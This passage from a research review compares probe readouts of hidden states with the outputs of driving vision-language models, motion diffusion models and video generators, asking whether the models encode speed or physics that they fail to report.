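The ranking method of Jin and colleagues would combine the strengths of both approaches. Recorded drives show when the ego vehicle began to brake, so a researcher could sort these moments by cause and rank the SAE features by how sharply they change for each cause. Suppressing the top features for red lights should then reduce braking at red lights more than suppressing random, equally active features does, and it should not reduce braking behind slower cars.

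## Readable inside the model but missing from its output

With a vision-language model, unlike the planners and forecasting transformers discussed so far, a researcher can ask how fast the car is going and compare the answer with a probe's estimate. If the probe is more accurate, the model may encode the speed but fail to report it. Part of the difference could also come from the probe's training, because the probe has learned from thousands of labelled examples how to turn hidden states into speeds, while the model answers without any such examples.

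### Three questions about speed

Winter, Englmeier and Flohr made this comparison in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, using nuScenes recordings. They showed ten models five front-camera frames covering two seconds and asked for the current speed of another vehicle marked with a green box, the ego vehicle's current speed, and the speed the ego vehicle should have three seconds later. The models answered either with a class (stopped, slow or moderate) or in km/h. For six of the models, the team also fitted linear probes to the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt.

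The table gives the range of macro-F1 over these six models, in per cent. Guessing at random would score 33.

| Speed | Spoken answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Marked vehicle, now | 14–42 | 29–50 |
| Ego vehicle, now | 23–41 | 74–82 |
| Ego vehicle, in three seconds | 14–55 | 62–68 |

The gap is widest for the ego vehicle's current speed. Probes on three of the models had average errors of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, while the models' own answers had average errors of 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. Always guessing the median speed gives an error of 10.5 km/h, so even the best of the models' answers were hardly better than that.

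The models' answers were also inconsistent. Across the three tasks, 15.6 per cent of the paired answers put a vehicle in one class but gave a number from the opposite end of the scale, such as "stopped" and more than 18 km/h. The reported speed therefore depends on how the question is worded, and so does the size of the gap between what can be read inside the model and what it outputs.

For future speed, the best model's stated answers are off by 10.6 km/h and the probes by 7.0 to 8.3 km/h. Using the true current speed as the prediction gives an error of 4.1 km/h. Using a probe's estimate of the current speed instead would give an error of roughly 6 to 7 km/h, if the probe's error were independent of the change in speed. The future-speed probes do no better than that, so they offer no evidence that the models predict a change in speed.

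### One frame, shuffled frames and false hints

With a single frame, the probes for current speed scored 56 to 62 per cent. A still image contains motion blur and shows what kind of road the car is on, and both are clues to its speed. Five frames raised the scores to between 74 and 82 per cent, so the hidden states contain information from comparing frames. The speed classes the models stated in their output hardly improved. The numbers they stated got closer to the truth for eight of the nine models that accept several frames, though most of these had been very inaccurate with one frame.

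Winter and colleagues then shuffled the four earlier frames and kept the current one last. Scores usually changed little. For Qwen3-VL, the probe's score for current speed fell from 77.3 to 76.5, and the score for the model's own answers fell from 40.9 to 40.1. They interpret this as a failure to use the order of events.

The shuffle test is weaker than it looks, because estimating speed depends little on frame order. At 36 km/h, the earlier frames were taken 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres behind the current position. After shuffling, the farthest frame is still from 20 metres back, and a model that encodes the clip's two-second length could compute the speed from that distance. It could also restore the order by sorting the frames by distance.

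The most informative test put the ego vehicle's true speed into the prompt next to the class definitions, so the model only had to compare a number with two thresholds. With one frame and this hint, the probes scored 95 to 97 per cent, while the models' written answers scored from 37 per cent for LLaVA-Video to 79 per cent for Qwen3-VL.

False hints, taken from one of the two wrong classes, reduced the median score to 11 per cent for current speed and 19 per cent for future speed. A model that repeated every false hint about current speed would score zero, so these models mostly repeated the hints. If the prompt contains a sensor reading, the hidden states will contain it too, and a safety monitor that checks the represented speed against the sensors may be comparing the reading with itself. Probing the models under false hints would show whether the hidden states still contain a speed estimate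 from the images.

### Another car's speed

The probes did much worse on the marked vehicle, and for two of the six models they scored lower than the models' own answers. This doesn't seem to be because the models lost track of the vehicle. Marking it in all five frames instead of one lowered the scores for the models' answers by an average of 0.6 percentage points, and the models named its type correctly in 74 per cent of cases.

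Asking about the vehicle did not help either. Winter and colleagues stored the hidden states after a question about ego speed and after a question about the other vehicle, and fitted probes for both speeds to each set. These are the median scores for the six models:

| Question | Probe for ego speed | Probe for the other vehicle's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed | 76.3% | 52.5% |
| Other vehicle's speed | 68.3% | 39.2% |

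The other vehicle's speed is easier to decode after a question about the ego vehicle. Winter and colleagues suggest that the models organise motion around the ego vehicle, whose movement shifts the whole image. Alternatively, the probe may estimate the other vehicle's speed from ego speed, since cars in a queue stop and start together. The models' answers show a similar dependence on ego speed. When the prompt included ego speed, the answers had a median rank correlation of 0.84 with ego speed, but only 0.34 with the speed the models were supposed to estimate.

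"Barely encoded" may also be too strong, because the probes read only one position, at the end of the prompt. The speed of a particular car could be stored at the image positions that show it. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in video generators. Probes that averaged the hidden states over a small disc around a moving ball (1 to 2 per cent of all positions) outperformed probes that averaged over every position.

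### Physics in generated human motion

Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, looked for hidden knowledge of physics in motion diffusion models and mostly didn't find it. The models in the study turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into six seconds of movement. At every denoising step, the model also estimates the finished motion, with 263 numbers for each frame. This estimate is much more detailed than a spoken answer, so a researcher can train a readout on it.

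Ghorbani recorded 6,000 motions from two versions of a model called MDM and 3,000 from another, MotionDiffuse, along with extra sets of jumps. Three of the properties computed from the finished motions were:

- *Dynamic balance*, the distance from the edge of the area under the feet to a point that shifts the body's centre of mass ahead according to its velocity. The shift is $v/\sqrt{g/h}$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $h$ the height of the centre of mass. At 1.3 metres per second and a height of 1 metre, it is about 42 centimetres.
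- *Flight*, which means that no foot touches the ground.
- *The fall rate* of a jump, from a parabola fitted to the height of the centre of mass. For a real body it is 9.81 m/s².

After a fifth of the denoising steps, the usual comparison suggested that the 50-step MDM contained information about the final motion's balance that was missing from its output. A linear probe on the model's best layer predicted that balance with an R² of 0.838, compared with 0.783 for computing balance directly from the model's estimate of the motion and 0.723 for a linear probe on that estimate.

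But the model computes its estimate from those same layers. If $a$ is a layer's output, $x_t$ the current noisy motion, $\hat x$ the estimate and $y$ a property of the final motion, the data processing inequality implies for MDM that

$$I(y;\hat x) \le I(y;a,x_t).$$

The internal state of such a model always contains at least as much Shannon information as its output, so this alone is not a new finding. The probe's advantage could mean that the model's estimate lacks some information about the final motion, or that the estimate contains this information in a form that a linear probe cannot use.

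### Conditional probing with the model's own estimate

To separate these possibilities, Ghorbani used the method of *Conditional probing*, which measures only what a hidden state adds to a baseline. Hewitt and colleagues designed it for language models, with word vectors as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from the hidden state's score had suggested that the language model RoBERTa loses information about parts of speech in its later layers. Conditional probing showed that it loses only the information already available from the word vectors.

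Ghorbani's baseline is the model's estimate of the finished motion. For regression readouts, the usable information that a layer adds depends only on the two R² values:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(a\to y\mid \hat x)=\frac12\ln\frac{1-R^2_{\hat x}}{1-R^2_{\hat x,\,a}}.$$

Each readout could be linear or a small neural network, and Ghorbani tuned it on prompts outside its training data. The combined readout could also ignore the layer, so a larger input would not lower its score merely by being harder to fit. The table gives R² after a fifth of the denoising steps, except for flight, where it gives the chance that the readout ranks a random frame in flight above a random frame on the ground.

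| Property and model | Estimate | Layer | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, MDM (50 steps) | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.000 |
| Balance, MDM (1,000 steps) | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.777 | −0.002 |
| Balance, MotionDiffuse | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 | 0.000 |
| Flight, MDM (50 steps) | 0.976 | 0.971 | 0.972 | −0.004 |
| Fall rate, MDM (50 steps) | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 | +0.077 |
| Fall rate, MDM (1,000 steps) | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.363 | +0.076 |
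| Fall rate, MotionDiffuse | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 | +0.025 |

For balance and flight, no layer of any model added more than 0.01 to R². This could mean that the method is insensitive, so Ghorbani added an artificial signal to a layer, strong enough to raise R² for balance by 0.005, and the method detected it.

The estimate had an advantage because its readout received both the 263 numbers per frame and physical quantities computed from them, such as the estimate's own balance. Without those quantities, the estimate only tied with the layer on MDM. They are legitimate inputs, since anyone can compute them from the model's output, but the result depends on how much effort goes into reading that output.

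The amount of training data also matters. With 25 training prompts, balance computed directly from the estimate scored 0.783, higher than the trained readouts of the estimate (0.757) and the layer (0.617). With 50 or more prompts, the trained readout of the estimate always scored higher than the layer's.

### The fall rate of jumps

The fall rate is the exception. In both versions of MDM, a layer added almost 0.08 in R² beyond what the estimate shows, or about 0.09 bits for the 50-step version. The timing of the jump does not explain this gain. In 92 per cent of the relevant frames of the 50-step model, the estimate already showed the figure in the air, and the layer still added 0.069 in those frames. Giving the readout the text prompt did not explain the gain either.

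The gain is also temporary, falling from 0.043 at 40 per cent of the denoising steps to below 0.02 from 60 per cent on. It has to vanish eventually, because the estimate becomes the finished motion. In MotionDiffuse the gain was smaller, and it disappeared in one of two repeat fits. MDM therefore contains information about the fall rate early in denoising that none of the tested readouts could get from its estimate, though a stronger readout might.

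In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with diffusion planners for cars. They generated 16 candidate paths per scene and trained linear probes to pick the best one after the first denoising step. In three of four settings, the probes chose better than a selector given the true quality of each candidate's preview, the path as it looked at that step. With one camera, for example, the probe's choices for the Alpamayo planner were on average 3.09 metres from the recorded path, compared with 3.41 metres for the selector's.

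The apparent hidden knowledge may instead reflect two advantages the probe had over the selector. The probe was trained on how early states relate to the final path, whereas the selector chose the best preview on the assumption that it would lead to the best path. The hidden states given to the probe also contained information from the cameras. A readout trained on both the preview and the camera information would be a fairer comparison.

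### What video generators know

The best-known version of the claim concerns video diffusion models, and Ghorbani's work is partly a response to it. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models "know more than they show". Esmati and colleagues ran three generators backward on existing videos and trained linear probes to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones. On the smallest generator, the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan, the probes were right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the video encoder V-JEPA 2. Probes on the generators' input, a compressed video called the latent, were right only 50 per cent of the time. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model constructs the signal itself.

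Ghorbani repeated the input test with Wan's latent, but scored pairs of possible and impossible clips of the same scene. Linear readouts were correct on 50 to 54 per cent of pairs. When Ghorbani first computed the absolute change between consecutive frames in each cell of a coarse grid, a linear readout reached 78 per cent. The input therefore already contained the information. The earlier baseline averaged the latent over the whole clip, which largely removes evidence of an object that vanishes halfway through.

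This shows that the input contains the information, but it doesn't rule out that the transformer does something useful with it. Ghorbani's readout was right only 62 per cent of the time on single clips. Esmati and colleagues' 81 per cent is an average over two benchmarks, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the transformer may well make plausibility much easier to read.

The probing results don't establish whether the models encode information that is missing from their output, because the probed hidden states came from existing videos, while the physical errors occur in videos that the models generate. A direct test would compare the hidden states and the output for the same generated clip.

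Kneifl and colleagues have better evidence that video generators themselves compute information about motion. They rendered balls that rolled, collided or flew through the air, added noise to the latents and probed three generators. For rolling speed, probes on the clean latent eventually matched probes on the hidden states. For gravity and launch angle, probes on the hidden states scored 0.40 to 0.69 higher in R², even with the least noise tested.

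The same objection applies to the size of that lead. For gravity, the input baseline averaged the latent over the whole clip and over a disc that followed the ball. This erases most of the information about where the ball was at each moment, which is needed to calculate gravity. A readout that tracked the ball and fitted a parabola to its path would probably do much better.

The averaging doesn't explain two other results. A single time step of the clean latent gave an R² of 0.07 to 0.12 for gravity, while the hidden states at a single time step gave 0.41 to 0.81, so the transformer must have brought in information from other time steps. In all three generators, pushing the hidden states along the probe's vector also made balls roll right that would have rolled left, while the opposite push never did. Ghorbani did not test whether the motion models use the information the probes read.

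### Five checks before claiming hidden knowledge

Ghorbani recommends five checks for anyone who wants to claim that a generator knows more than it shows:

1. Read the model's own estimate as carefully as its hidden states, with the same kinds of readout and the same tuning. Report what each layer adds, and plant a known signal to make sure that the method would detect a real gain.
2. Score examples within the same prompt or scene, so that a probe cannot succeed by recognising the scene. Repeat the comparison with different amounts of training data.
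3. Try simple fixed transformations of the input before concluding that it lacks a property.
4. Find out what makes the target vary. Ghorbani's first gravity score mostly measured whether a body floated or fell, not how fast it fell.
5. If the aim is to stop bad samples early, compare the probe with a score computed from the preview, and report what a perfect detector would save. For the 50-step MDM, stopping motions whose estimate already floated saved 3 to 7 per cent of the computing time, and a perfect detector would have saved only 7 to 15.

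### How much of the speed gap do labels explain?

The comparison in the driving study was uneven because the probes learned from 6,000 labelled examples, while the model answered without learning from any. The hint test suggests that this matters a great deal for the three classes. Even with the true speed in the prompt, the probes led by 18 to 60 percentage points, so much of the original 36-to-52-point gap may come from turning a speed into the right word.

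Labels also explain errors of scale. If a model always output half the true speed, its error in km/h would be large, but a few labelled examples would show that the outputs need doubling. Rescaling cannot change the order of the outputs, however, and that order was poor. The rank correlation with the true speed was 0.30 to 0.58 for the model's output speeds and 0.81 to 0.87 for the probes.

If speeds were normally distributed, the best rescaling would leave an error of about $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times that of a constant guess, where $\rho$ is the correlation. By this estimate, the model's rescaled answers would still be off by 8.6 to 10 km/h. The same formula gives 5.2 to 6.2 km/h for the probes, close to their measured errors, so the approximation seems reasonable. Correcting the scale would therefore leave much of the gap in km/h between the answers and the probes.

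However, the number a model states is only its first choice. The probabilities it assigns to other possible answers contain more information, and a readout trained on them would be the closest equivalent of Ghorbani's. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, trained such a readout for Qwen3-VL, one of the models in the driving study, on questions about matching points or shapes in two images. For exact copies of a shape, the probe was still 21 percentage points ahead of this readout. Removing or amplifying what the probe read in that case changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, which suggests that the model's answer did not depend on it. The probe's lead was under 3 points for matching points in photographs of the same surface, and it had no lead for matching parts of different objects. Speed could therefore show a large gap or little to none.

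Something similar could be true of the speed probes, which read the last layer's output at the end of the prompt. In a transformer that writes one token at a time, that output serves only to predict the next token. The prompt requires an answer in a fixed format that starts with a bracket, so the output probably helps to produce the bracket rather than the speed. The speed given in the answer has to come from earlier layers or other positions. Winter and colleagues often found even higher probe scores in earlier layers, so the information is available there too, but it is unknown whether the model uses it to answer.

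A few examples in the prompt may not be enough to close such gaps, but training on more labels helps. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed the language model Llama 3.1 for the capabilities that a query requires, and the probes still beat the model's answers when the prompt included four examples. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) asked eight language models for the geometric relation between two parts of a technical drawing. The answers had a macro-F1 of 0.03 to 0.34, against 0.68 to 0.73 for the probes. Fine-tuning three of the models on only 400 labelled pairs improved their answers substantially.

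Winter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on 20,275 examples, after which the gap for current ego speed was gone:

| Qwen3-VL | Probe | Spoken answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77.3% | 40.9% |
| After fine-tuning | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Only the language model fine-tuned | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Only the vision encoder fine-tuned | 85.9% | 87.6% |

When they fine-tuned it on km/h instead, the spoken answers erred by 2.9 and the probe by 3.0.

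Fine-tuning also raised the probe's score by 12 points, so it changed the hidden states as well as giving the model practice in answering. In the last row, the language model was frozen, and changes to the vision encoder alone raised the score for the model's own answers to 87.6 per cent. The language model could therefore already name the right class when it received the images in a suitable form. Since changing either the language model or the vision encoder was enough, the success of fine-tuning does not show which one caused the original failure.

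Fine-tuning may still have largely taught the model one way of answering. When asked for a number, the version trained on classes erred by 15.5 km/h, compared with 10.4 km/h before any fine-tuning. But the version trained on numbers scored 88.7 per cent on classes, almost as well as the version trained on classes.

The gap also closed for the other vehicle's class after fine-tuning, with the probe rising from 41.1 to 69.9 per cent and the model's own answers from 30.5 to 71.0 per cent. Most of the probe's improvement must come from better hidden states, because the original ones contained little that the probe could read. The probe's speed estimates were still off by 8.1 km/h after fine-tuning, compared with 11.7 km/h for a constant guess.

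A fair version of the original comparison would leave Qwen3-VL unchanged and train two readouts on the same 6,000 examples, one on the probabilities of the possible answers and one on those probabilities plus the hidden state. If the second readout did better, the gap would measure how much information about speed is in the model but missing from its answer.

A driving model's planned path matters more than its spoken answer. Alpamayo's paths have a point every tenth of a second, so the spacing of the first few points implies a current speed. If that speed is accurate but the spoken answer is wrong, the error is in the model's language output, and the car can still drive at the right speed.
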